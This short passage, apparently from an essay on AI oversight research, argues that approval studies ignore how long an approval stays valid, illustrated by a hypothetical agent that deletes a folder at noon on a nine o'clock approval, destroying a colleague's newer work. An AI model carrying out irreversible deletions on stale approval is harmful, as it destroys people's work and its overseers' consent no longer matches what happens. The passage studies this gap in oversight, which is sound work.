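The separation seems to have done more harm to work on the question about area and time. Neither the debate experiments nor the approval studies measured how long a sound decision stays sound, which matters for AI agents as well as weapons. Suppose a user checks a folder at nine, finds only old files and approves an agent's request to delete it at the end of a long job. At eleven a colleague saves new work there, and at noon the agent deletes everything. A study of approvals would count this as good oversight,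 because the user read the request carefully and made no mistake at nine.
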